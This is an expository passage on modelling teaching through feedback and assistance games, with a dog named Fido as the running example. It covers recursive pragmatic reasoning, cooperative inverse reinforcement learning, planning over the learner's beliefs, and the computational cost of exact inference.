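One result carries over to rewards and punishments almost unchanged. Suppose an owner only ever praises or stays silent. Praise is true only of right steps, and silence is possible after any step, so the two correspond to "excellent" and "good" in the earlier table. On the middle tile, where Fido begins with a 0.25 belief that his step was right, silence from T0 lowers it to 0.14. Silence from T1, who would have praised a right step seven times out of eight, lowers it to 0.04. L1 infers that silence is evidence of a wrong step by reasoning that a helpful owner would have praised a right one, whereas I-SABL had to learn this from a trainer's record.

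If the teacher can scold as well as praise, and right and wrong actions are equally likely, the learner learns nothing from silence, however many levels deep the two reason about each other. Mutual reasoning only makes the teacher give feedback more often. When $\alpha$ is 1, the rate rises from half of steps to two thirds and stays there with deeper reasoning. Whether or not the teacher can scold, the learner has to assume that the teacher is still paying attention.

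A larger difficulty is where the table comes from. In Frank and Goodman's speech act model, speaker and listener already know the meanings of the words they share. Shafto and colleagues work with what they call natural signs, examples that are themselves evidence about what is being taught, as a cell inside the stretch is evidence about the stretch. They contrast these with arbitrary signs such as words, whose meaning people have to learn or negotiate. A biscuit seems to fall in between. Because it is pleasant, a dog might connect it with doing well, but the dog can't tell from the biscuit alone whether it means "this was the best step", "this was acceptable" or "I am fond of you".

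A convention could grow from a slight initial bias, but only if both parties are fairly sharp and lean the same way at the start. Suppose both start from a table in which a biscuit is only slightly more likely after a right step than after a wrong one, 55% against 45%, and the owner's other signal has the opposite bias. At a sharpness of 1, the recursion leaves the table unchanged. At a sharpness of 2, the learner's belief after a biscuit that the step was right rises from 0.55 to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96 over four rounds. The models assume that the parties lean the same way at the start, but for a new owner with a new dog, that agreement is most of what needs explaining.

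In these models, a signal is also worth sending only for its effect on what the learner believes. A cost term can include the price of the steak, but the equations leave out Fido's pleasure in eating it and the pain of a shock. A learner that partly maximizes reward could interpret every signal correctly and still repeat an action just to get another biscuit.

Finally, a teacher who gives examples can choose which example to give, while Fido's owner has to respond to whatever he has just done, and she has very few signals to choose from. The cooperative index can't be higher than the number of signals divided by the number of targets. She has three signals (praise, scolding and silence) and there are 2,592 target policies in his yard, so a single signal gives Fido at most one chance in 864 of guessing the whole policy. However deeply they reason about each other, she will need a long sequence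 of signals, and the best signal at each step may depend on what she plans to teach him later.

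## Planning feedback over many steps

The models of mutual reasoning described so far cover one signal at a time. Over a lesson, each signal also changes what the learner tries next, so the most helpful signal now may leave the teacher with less to comment on later.

### Four mats in a row

Suppose four mats lie in a row and Fido's owner wants him to sit on one of them. At first he thinks each mat is equally likely. He sits on one, she responds, and he moves to another, until he is certain which mat she means. If she can say only "right" or "wrong", he needs one response when his first mat is right and two when his second is. Otherwise he needs three, because a third "wrong" leaves only one mat. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4, or 2.25 responses.

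Now suppose she has three signals: "right", "near" for one mat away, and "far" for anything further. Fido starts on mat 2, and if he hears "near" he tries mat 1 next.

| Mat she means | First signal | Second signal | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "near" | "right" | 2 |
| 2 | "right" | none | 1 |
| 3 | "near" | "far" | 2 |
| 4 | "far" | none | 1 |

The average falls to 1.5. No code with three signals can have a lower average, because at most two of the four mats can be identified by the first signal alone.

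The saving depends on both of them knowing the code. Suppose Fido is the action-signaling learner, with $k = 2$, and interprets "near" as mild praise of 0.5. His belief that mat 2 is correct rises from 0.25 to 0.48, so he stays there and hears "near" again. After three such signals, he is 87% sure of the wrong mat.

One code can also be better than another over a whole lesson even if it is no better after the first signal. With only two distinct signals available, the owner could first tell Fido whether the mat is in his half of the row or the other half, and then say "right" or "wrong" to his next try. This always takes two signals, compared with an average of 2.25 for "right" and "wrong" alone. Yet after the first signal, Fido's chance of guessing the mat is 1/2 with either code, so the cooperative index, which scores a single signal, rates them equally.

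Fido's own choices matter in the same way. Suppose there are five mats in a row and the signals are "right", "near" and "far". Fido needs 1.8 signals on average if he starts on mat 2, but 1.6 if he starts at the end of the row. His chance of guessing correctly after the first signal is 3/5 in both cases.

### Planning over what the learner believes

To compare whole lessons, we can treat teaching as a Markov decision process of its own. A state is now a pair: the state of the world $s$, including the step the learner has just taken, and the learner's belief $b$. The teacher's action is her signal $f$. Bayes' rule turns the old belief and the signal into a new belief $b'$. The learner chooses its next step using $b'$, and the world moves to $s'$. If $r_T$ is whatever the teacher counts as success on each step, her values satisfy a Bellman equation:

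$$V(s,b) = \max_f \Big(r_T + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',b')\big]\Big)$$

For the mats, $r_T$ is −1 for every signal and $\gamma$ is 1, so the teacher wants to finish in as few signals as possible. If $\gamma$ is 0, she considers only the immediate effect of each signal, as T1 did when choosing between "good" and "excellent".

The teacher knows the target, so if she also knows the learner's belief, she knows the full present state. She still has to allow for chance, for instance when Fido picks at random between two mats he thinks equally likely. The number of states is a problem because even with four mats, the learner can hold infinitely many different beliefs.

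### From demonstrations to biscuits

Much of the work on this kind of planning concerns demonstrations, in which the teacher does the task herself. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who compares whole routes. She chooses each route with probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the truth, raised to a power $\alpha$, as in the teacher's rule from rational pedagogy.

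Suppose Fido watches his owner walk to the house. Of the six shortest routes, only the path avoids the flowers. If she minds walking through the flowers, she takes the path. If she doesn't mind and just wants to get home, she is equally likely to take any of the six. When she takes the path, L0's belief that she minds rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 1/6), or 0.86. But if she doesn't mind and wants Fido to know it, she can show him by walking through the flowers, which takes no longer. With $\alpha$ at 1, she would take the path only one time in 36. L1 accounts for this, so its belief that she minds rises to 0.97 when she takes the path.

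This model has no separate term for what the route costs the teacher. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, added one, and had the teacher plan step by step over the world and the observer's belief. On each step she receives

$$r_{\text{show}} = r(s,a,s') + \kappa\,\big[b'(\text{truth}) - b(\text{truth})\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary task reward. The second is the gain in the observer's belief in the truth, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$ that sets how much the teacher cares about teaching. In their grid, reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping on a dangerous tile lost 2. Leaving discounting aside, a teacher with $\kappa = 10$ would cross a dangerous tile only if doing so raised the observer's belief in the truth by more than 0.2. She might also walk back and forth over a safe tile, because each visit is further evidence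 that the tile is safe. People asked to show the task sometimes did this too.

The second term looks like an invitation to raise and lower the observer's belief repeatedly, in the way that a learner can farm biscuits. It isn't one. Write $b_t$ for the belief in the truth at step $t$. The discounted gains over a lesson add up to

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t\, b_{t+1} - b_0$$

The sum, with its factor of $1-\gamma$, is a weighted average of the observer's later beliefs, with more weight on the earlier ones, so the teacher does best by making the observer's beliefs accurate early and keeping them accurate. When $\gamma$ is 1, only the final belief matters. If the bonus were $\gamma b' - b$ instead, it would be a potential-based shaping reward of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell studied. Over an endless lesson, it would leave the teacher's best plan unchanged and so give the teacher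 no incentive to teach.

Much of this carries over to rewards and punishments. The signal replaces the teacher's own step, and the belief term stays the same. The task reward, however, now comes from the learner's steps. The owner responds after Fido has taken a step, so her signal can affect only later rewards.

A teacher also has much less control over what the lesson is about when she gives feedback than when she demonstrates. Suppose the owner doesn't mind Fido walking on the flowers, but he thinks it equally likely that she does. Every step along the path is right in either case, so L0 stays on the path. Praise for those steps is as likely if she minds as if she doesn't, and the same is true of scolding, so neither changes his belief about the flowers. He reaches the house having learned nothing about them, and tomorrow he will do the same. Her praise for a single step into the flowers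 would lower his belief that she minds from 0.5 to 0.1, but he never takes one. As a demonstrator, she could have walked through them herself. His ignorance does no harm in this yard, but it would in one where the short way home crosses a flowerbed.

### When the teacher cannot see the belief

All of this assumes that the teacher knows $b$. She can calculate it if she knows the learner's prior and feedback model and remembers all their past interactions. Ho and colleagues (2018) make this assumption and acknowledge that it rarely holds. If the teacher doesn't know $b$, she needs a belief about the learner's belief. Her problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner has to act without seeing the whole state. Ho and colleagues cite Rafferty and colleagues (2016) for a model of teaching as this kind of planning.

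The learner's behaviour gives the teacher some evidence of how he interprets her feedback. Suppose the owner thinks Fido is equally likely to know the code for the mats or to hear both "near" and "far" only as "wrong". He is on mat 2, she says "far", and he goes to mat 4. A dog that knew the code would always do this, and a dog that didn't would do it a third of the time, so her belief that he knows the code rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If he had gone to mat 1, she would have been sure that he didn't know it, and could have gone back to "right" and "wrong".

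A learner's move shows which option it prefers but not how sure it is, so the learner can help by also signalling its confidence. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, designed such a signal for a robot that learns to sort objects into bins from a person's examples. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot looks toward the bin where it expects the object to go. It turns its head at a speed proportional to the probability it gives to that prediction, so a slow turn means it is unsure.

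They first tested the idea on simulated teachers who didn't know what the learner believed at the start or which features of the objects it could take into account. When the learner only had a bad prior, its signals helped the teachers choose better examples, and it learned more. When the learner lacked a feature it needed, no choice of examples could have taught it the task, but teachers could still use its signals to see that it was stuck and stop teaching. Teachers who got no signals greatly overestimated how much it had learned.

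Huang and colleagues then ran two studies with people, one online with a virtual learner and one with a real robot that signalled with its gaze. The signals could improve both the teachers' estimates of what the learner knew and the learner's accuracy. With the robot, the benefits were greater when teachers had been told what its gaze meant. Some teachers who had not been told took the gaze for an acknowledgement, or thought the robot was only looking where it needed to look. Signals from learner to teacher therefore also need a shared code.

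A teacher who gives rewards and punishments can watch the learner act, which she can't do when the learner only watches demonstrations. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people gave more informative rewards when the learner looked toward its intended action before acting. If Fido hears "far" and turns his head toward mat 1, his owner can correct him before he gets up.

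### Assistance games

In the models above, the teacher plans while the learner only reacts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which both plan, under the name in its title. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot begins with only a prior over its possible values. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward.

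The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. The human still has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for both. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a variant in which the shared reward is the accuracy of the robot's inference. This variant is the cooperative inference problem of Yang and colleagues.

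An example in the 2016 paper shows how each player's best strategy depends on the other's. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to ignore it will conclude from the two staples that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. It will act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot will conclude that $\theta$ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's output by giving up 0.02 from her own.

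Her best reply to this robot is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot should now interpret two staples as a sign that $\theta$ is below 0.45. The average of $\theta$ given two staples falls to about 0.22, but making 90 staples is still the robot's best response. Neither player can now do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

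Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every such game has a best pair of strategies that depend on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief. To find this pair, they imagine a coordinator who gives both players their instructions before the human learns $\theta$. A person and her new robot have no such coordinator, and the paper leaves open how they would arrive at matching strategies by themselves.

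### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human in this game with one who only tends to choose better actions. Let $Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)$ be the total reward the pair can expect after actions $a_H$ and $a_R$, if the robot's belief is $b$ and the human wants $\theta$. Then

$$P(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)\big)$$

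$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\; b(\theta)$$

The first equation has the form of reward-rational choice, where $\beta$ is again the human's reliability, and it supplies the likelihood for Bayes' rule in the second. The equations are circular because the human's choice depends on $Q$, $Q$ depends on what the robot will do next, and the robot's next action depends on how it interprets her choice. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium is a choice rule and an interpretation that together satisfy both equations. Fisac and colleagues find it by working backwards from the last step of the task.

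The equations resemble the fixed point of Shafto and colleagues, but the human here wants the task done well, and she improves the robot's belief only as far as that helps the task. Fisac and colleagues also assume that she sees the robot's action before choosing her own, as happens in evaluative feedback. They assume only that she can infer the robot's belief from its behaviour, and they count her mistakes about it as part of the noise in her choices.

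They tested the equilibrium in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. With $\beta$ at 5, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time. When the human acted as if the robot already knew the recipe, and the robot interpreted her actions on that basis, they succeeded only 46% of the time. With a much more erratic human ($\beta$ at 1), the success rates were 29% and 24%, so mutual reasoning helped little when her actions were mostly noise. The simulated humans behaved as their robots expected, but real people may not.

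In a similar game, even doing nothing can be informative. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a human wants either a sandwich, made from two pieces of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one piece of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes. On every turn each player can prepare one ingredient or none, and the robot begins with the meat. A human who ignored the robot might start with meat or bread for the sandwich, or with any of the three ingredients for the soup. If she started with bread, the robot would be only 60% sure that she wanted the sandwich. In the best joint solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. She prepares nothing on the turn she waits, but the robot can infer that she wants the sandwich, because she would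 have started with tomatoes if she had wanted soup. L1 reasons the same way when an owner who would have praised a right step stays silent.

An equilibrium doesn't always require many rounds of reasoning. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and have one more each to place. One target shape needs both of these blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places hers at the side. A literal robot expects this every time if she wants the first shape, and half the time if she wants the second. If it started with a belief of $b$ in the first shape, its new belief is at most

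$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

When $b$ is 0.25, this is 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing the human's block on top would have been wrong too. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, she has no move that will get her the first shape.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have placed her block on top, since that would have made her goal obvious. It therefore infers the first shape from a block at the side. As the human becomes more reliable, the robot's belief approaches certainty, whatever the value of $b$. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round, in which the human anticipates the literal robot and the robot anticipates that human, reaches the best possible result under two conditions. Each goal must end up with actions that no other goal shares, and using those actions must not make the team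 do worse. The sandwich example fails the second condition if waiting delays the meal.

Their proof also assumes that the human imagines a literal robot that sometimes errs. If she expected it to complete the wrong shape every time, both of her moves would look equally bad, and she would have no reason to choose the one that sends the message.

### What is different about feedback

A human in one of these games can give feedback as one of her actions, but a biscuit differs from a block or a tomato in that it does nothing for the task itself. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, work out what such a signal is worth from the actions that follow it:

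$$U(\text{signal}, \text{goal}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{signal})\; U(a, \text{goal})$$

In an assistance game, a signal that changes the learner's belief but not its behaviour adds no value. For example, if Fido will never leave his present yard, and the path there gets him home as quickly as crossing the flowers would, then teaching him that he may walk on the flowers adds no value. A teacher with a positive $\kappa$ would still want him to know.

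Feedback also has no built-in meaning. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) base the meaning of a demonstration on what someone would do if they were only carrying out the task. Tomatoes suggest soup even to a robot that doesn't know anyone is trying to teach it. A nod or a buzzer has no such starting point, so opposite conventions can work equally well, as with "good" and "excellent". Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to choose the pairing that seems most natural, such as a blue button for a blue object, and think robots will have to do the same.

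An assistance game assumes that the robot and the human share the same payoff. This assumption can fail when the learner enjoys the feedback itself. Suppose Fido likes biscuits, and his owner gives him one for each correct choice of mat but stops once she is sure he has learned. He then has a reason to pick the wrong mat sometimes. His owner can no longer take his mistakes as evidence of what he believes, and the results above don't apply, because they depend on a shared payoff.

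## Counting the cost and reducing it

A yard of 25 tiles with four possible steps on each allows $4^{25}$ target policies, or about $10^{15}$. A learner that applied Bayes' rule by brute force would have to check all of them after every biscuit it received, which would take about 13 days at a billion policies per second. The designer of a learner for a real garden therefore has to leave out part of this computation.

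### What each learner costs

The action-signaling learner needs only 100 numbers if it starts by treating the tiles as independent, so that learning the right step on one doesn't change its beliefs about the others. Each signal depends only on the step Fido took and the step the target recommends on that tile, so the learner's belief in a whole policy always equals the product of 25 separate beliefs, one per tile. The learner keeps four numbers for each tile, and a signal on one tile changes only that tile's four. This gives exactly the same answers as the 13-day calculation.

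This makes lessons longer, because the learner has to hear about every tile separately. With a teacher who says "right" or "wrong" and makes no mistakes, finding the right one of four options takes 2.25 responses on average, as it did with the four mats, so 25 tiles take about 56. A learner that knows the target is one of 192 candidates, as in Loftin and colleagues' grid, could need only eight if each answer ruled out half of those remaining. The independent learner also has to start again in a new yard, because it knows nothing about flowers or houses.

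Reasoning about reward functions restores this kind of generalization, but the learner must solve one planning problem for each hypothesis. The table of values for the yard has 100 entries. With a discount factor of 0.9, 66 passes of the Bellman equation cut the largest error to a thousandth of its initial size. That takes 6,600 updates for one reward function and about 1.3 million for 192 of them, which a laptop can do in seconds at most. If the learner does this before the lesson and stores the results, each signal requires only 192 multiplications.

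Long lists of hypotheses require a lot of computation. If the owner might separately like or dislike Fido standing on each of the 25 tiles, there are $2^{25}$ reward functions, about 34 million, and planning for all of them takes more than 200 billion updates. Describing tiles by a few features, such as flowers and gravel, keeps the list short, but then the learner can never discover that she minds him standing on one particular tile.

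Mutual reasoning adds little computation as long as the teacher thinks about one signal at a time. L1 interprets a signal by rescaling a table of signals against hypotheses. With three signals and 192 hypotheses, the table has 576 entries, and each further round of reasoning goes over them again. If the tiles are independent, 12 entries are enough. T1 compares signals by how each would change L0's belief in the truth, and a signal about one tile doesn't change L0's beliefs about the other 24, so T1 can ignore those tiles in the comparison.

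A teacher who plans a whole lesson cannot use that shortcut, because Fido's beliefs about the other tiles determine where he goes next. Ten steps with three possible signals each give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences of signals, and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. If Fido also picks at random among four moves at each step, ten steps give about 62 billion possible histories.

She doesn't have to treat all of these separately. If all ten signals concern the same step on the same tile, L0's belief depends only on how many of each kind it received, and there are just 66 possible tallies. Planning over beliefs therefore treats all histories that lead to the same belief as one. In a real lesson, though, Fido steps on different tiles, so far fewer histories lead to the same belief.

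Uncertainty about the other party multiplies the number of entries in the table again. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (2025) extends the speech act model to conversations by giving each party a belief about the shared target and another about what its partner privately knows. A learner that similarly tracked both the target and the trainer's habits, with 192 possible targets and three possible sets of trainer habits, would have 576 combinations to consider.

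### What the hardness proofs cover

An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Planning is much harder when the state is only partly visible, as in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even if the plan has no more steps than the problem has states. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

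This theorem applies to planners with incomplete information, such as an owner who doesn't know what Fido believes or a robot that doesn't know what its user wants. It doesn't apply to an owner who knows Fido's belief exactly. The theorem is also about POMDPs in general, and teaching problems may be easier because they are special cases in which the hidden target usually stays fixed.

*Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?* (Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues, 2021) proves, with very few assumptions, that the learner's task is NP-hard. The learner hears signals, sees what each refers to, and has to find the most probable lexicon, where a lexicon is any table of which signals can stand for which things. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

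The problem stays NP-hard even when the learner has heard only one signal, knows what type of speaker it is listening to, and can quickly compute the prior and the speaker's probabilities for any single lexicon. As with a sudoku, checking a given solution is easy but finding one is hard. With 50 words and 25 things to talk about, the learner has $2^{1250}$ lexicons to search, or about $10^{376}$.

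Fido faces a version of the problem in the proof if he has to work out what his owner's signals mean from every logically possible code, but not if he already knows the feedback model. With three signals and four kinds of step, there are only 4,096 codes. A long list of possibilities doesn't by itself make the problem intractable. The action-signaling learner deals exactly with $10^{15}$ policies using 100 numbers, but only because its prior treats the tiles separately, whereas the theorem allows priors that connect every entry in the lexicon with every other. Woensdregt and colleagues warn that people's intuitions about which problems are intractable are regularly mistaken, and that special cases of Bayesian inference need not be as hard as the general problem.

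NP-hardness also concerns exact answers in the worst case. A learner may still find a good enough answer quickly in the cases it usually meets, and the methods below all depend on something like this.

### A cheaper Bellman update

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved assistance games by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the human learns what she wants. The coordinator therefore has to choose a complete rule for her, with an action for every possible goal. If she has $|A_H|$ actions, the robot has $|A_R|$ and there are $|\Theta|$ goals, the coordinator has

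$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

options on every turn. With three signals and the four mats, the human's part of this is already $3^4$, or 81 rules. With 192 targets, it is about $4 \times 10^{91}$.

Malik and colleagues noticed that the algorithm can skip nearly all of these rules. The robot's plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a_R$ to take now and a further plan $v(a_H)$ for each action the human might take in reply. Because the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, it has already computed the value of each further plan when it evaluates the present step. The human knows the goal, so for each goal the algorithm can look up the value of each of her actions and keep the best. For the mats, it makes 12 comparisons for each plan instead of checking 81 rules.

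In the notation of the Bellman equation, the value of the plan in state $s$, where $s$ now includes the human's goal, is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s,a_H,a_R,s')\; \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s')$$

$T$ gives the chance of reaching $s'$ after both actions. The learner doesn't know the true state, so it averages $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ over its belief to get the plan's value. Malik and colleagues proved that this update still finds the best pair of strategies and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$. They also showed that the human needn't be perfectly rational. One can replace the maximum with an average over her actions, as long as their probabilities depend on the values she assigns them.

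The trick relies on the human knowing her goal. If she were uncertain about it too, the algorithm couldn't evaluate her actions one goal at a time.

They measured the gain in their cooking game with two ingredients, counting the seconds that exact planning took with each update.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Improved update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 |
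| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 |

Adding ingredients slowed the computation much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, while the improved one took five seconds, far longer than it needed for any number of recipes in the table. The number of plans grows quickly because each plan has to include a response to everything the human might do. With two ingredients, each player has three options per turn (either ingredient or nothing), so a plan for three turns contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 decisions, and there are $3^{13}$ such plans, or 1.6 million. With three ingredients, there are 21 decisions with four options each, which makes about $4 \times 10^{12}$ plans. The algorithm discards inferior plans along the way, so it never has to consider all of them, but the improved update doesn't prevent this growth.

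For larger games, Malik and colleagues used their update in approximate planners. One simulates many possible games and concentrates on the promising branches. With six or seven ingredients and 30,000 simulated games, only the version with the improved update could solve the task. With four ingredients and four recipes, the improved version averaged 0.63 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.43 for the standard version.

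Another planner works out the best plan only for a sample of beliefs. At any other belief, it uses whichever of those plans is worth the most there. Its error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_B$ is the greatest distance from any belief the learner could reach to the nearest one in the sample. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the differences between their probabilities.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bound is $100\,\epsilon_B$, so a guaranteed error of 0.1 requires a sampled belief within 0.001 of every reachable one. If every belief is reachable, that takes a sample of about a thousand beliefs with two possible targets and at least 400 million with four. Such planners usually do better than their guarantees, but the guarantee itself soon becomes too expensive to obtain.

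In the cooking game, the extra computation was worthwhile. A robot that assumed its user would ignore it failed to complete the right recipe up to half the time, while the joint solution always succeeded. But most of that benefit depended on the user choosing her actions with the robot's inferences in mind. In a test with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated user did this, even if she sometimes erred. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no errors and about 40% if she did.

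### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac looked for games in which the robot can skip planning over beliefs. They build the robot's reasoning from four imagined players.

| Player | What it does | Closest term for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | A human who acts as if she were alone | T0 |
| R1 | A robot that applies Bayes' rule, assuming H0 | L0 |
| H2 | A human who anticipates R1 | T1 |
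| R3 | A robot that applies Bayes' rule, assuming H2 | L1 |

Only R3 acts. It simulates the other three and evaluates the future by assuming that it will know the goal for certain from the next step on. This assumption is usually too optimistic, but it replaces planning over beliefs with one ordinary planning problem per goal.

In the block example, the human wants either the low shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or the tall shape, with one at the side and one on top. R1's difficulty comes from counting H0's options. Suppose the same move is right for both goals, and H0 has $k$ equally good moves for the true goal and $m$ for its rival. She makes the shared move with probability $1/k$ in one case and $1/m$ in the other, so a belief of $b$ in the true goal becomes

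$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

For the low shape, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2, so the ceiling is $2b/(1+b)$. When $k$ and $m$ are equal and both goals allow the same moves, R1 learns nothing. The ceiling already assumes a human who never makes mistakes, so greater confidence in her can't raise it.

To see how R3 gets past the ceiling, suppose $b$ is 0.25 and the team scores +1 for each block in the right place and −1 for each in the wrong one. If the human places her block at the side, R1's belief in the low shape rises to 0.4. R1 then expects a score of 0.8 from putting its block at the side and 1.2 from putting it on top. If it always chose the option with the higher expected score, it would always build the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac instead have it choose by the softmax rule with a sharpness $\beta_R$ of 1, which adds some randomness, so it puts its block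 at the side 40% of the time. H2 works out what each of her moves would earn, given that R1 chooses this way.

| Her move | Chance that R1 replies at the side | Expected score if she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The side is now the better move if she wants the low shape, and the top is better if she wants the tall one. When she was thinking only about blocks, both moves were equally good for the tall shape. R3 can now read a block at the side as a sign of the low shape. If it takes H2's reliability $\beta_H$ to be 2, its belief in the low shape rises from 0.25 to 0.55, which is enough for it to place its own block correctly. The belief rises to 0.86 if $\beta_H$ is 5, and to 0.99 if it is 10.

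The imagined R1 has to be wrong sometimes, but not too often. With $\beta_R$ at 10, it would hardly ever put its block at the side, so H2's two moves would earn her nearly the same. R3 would then have to assume a $\beta_H$ of about 80, instead of 5, to reach the same 0.86. The required $\beta_H$ grows exponentially with $\beta_R$ whenever $b$ is below 1/3. An almost random R1 is also a problem, because someone who wants the tall shape then has little reason to prefer the top.

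One round gives the best possible result if each goal has its own moves and using them doesn't lower the team's payoff. No pair of strategies can achieve a higher payoff than the team could if both players knew the goal, and under these conditions R3 and H2 achieve that maximum for every goal. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because both receive the same payoff and it is already at its maximum.

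Lazarski and Fisac turn this into an algorithm that checks the conditions as it goes:

1. Work out what H0 would do for each goal.
2. For each move the human could make, compute R1's belief and its chance of each reply.
3. For each goal, find the moves with the highest expected score for H2.
4. Stop and report failure if a move belongs to two goals or would cost the team anything.
5. Otherwise, keep the list as a dictionary. When the human moves, look up the goal and act on it.

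The amount of computation is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human moves times the number of robot moves, which gives eight combinations for the blocks. The algorithm also requires the value of each combination when the goal is known, so the ordinary planning problems still have to be solved.

The tests are calculations, not trials with users. Lazarski and Fisac computed both robots' beliefs in the block example for a range of priors and levels of reliability. As they made the human more reliable, R1's belief leveled off at $2b/(1+b)$, while R3's continued toward 1. With a prior of only 0.01, the reliability R3 needed changed with $\beta_R$ as the theory predicts.

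Fido's owner would fail the first condition if she tried this with biscuits in a yard with 192 targets. No two goals may share a signal, and praise, scolding and silence can separate at most three. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the case where a move only narrows down the goals. The owner's signals don't set back the task, which helps with the second condition. A designer would also have to start the hierarchy from a T0 with some fixed rule for praise, because H0 has no reason to hand out biscuits, which don't move any blocks.

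Outside games of this kind, stopping early gives up some accuracy to save computation. In the example of "good" and "excellent", the first round of mutual reasoning raised the chance of a right guess by 0.13, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.03, and each round took the same amount of computation. For a long table of signals and hypotheses, a fourth round is hard to justify.

### Asking instead of inferring

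A learner that isn't sure what a signal meant can also ask. Linguists call it other-initiated repair when a listener indicates a problem and the speaker fixes it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* compares conversations in 12 languages from five continents and reports that people use this kind of repair frequently and its basic structure is the same in all of them. Other animals seem to have few such mechanisms, if any. A robot could use repair too, but *Incorporating Interaction in Models of Language Use* notes that computational models have largely ignored the option.

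Suppose Fido could talk. His owner, T0, calls his step "good", and he believes with probability 1/3 that it was the best one. He could bring his doubt below 1/100 by reasoning up to L49, or he could ask "the best one?" and find out. T0 says "good" after three quarters of his steps, so asking every time she says it would take an average of 1.75 exchanges per step instead of one.

Whether the learner should ask a question depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the trouble of asking. If L0 doesn't ask, it guesses "acceptable" and is wrong a third of the time, so it should ask if a mistake is more than three times as bad as asking. L1 reasons more and would be wrong only a fifth of the time, so it has less need to ask and should do so only if a mistake is more than five times as bad.

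van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020), in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, compared the two strategies with simulated agents and an analysis of computational complexity. Agents with a simple way to ask for repair needed less computation than agents that reasoned about each other, and paid for it with longer interactions. How efficient this was depended heavily on the particular repair mechanism.

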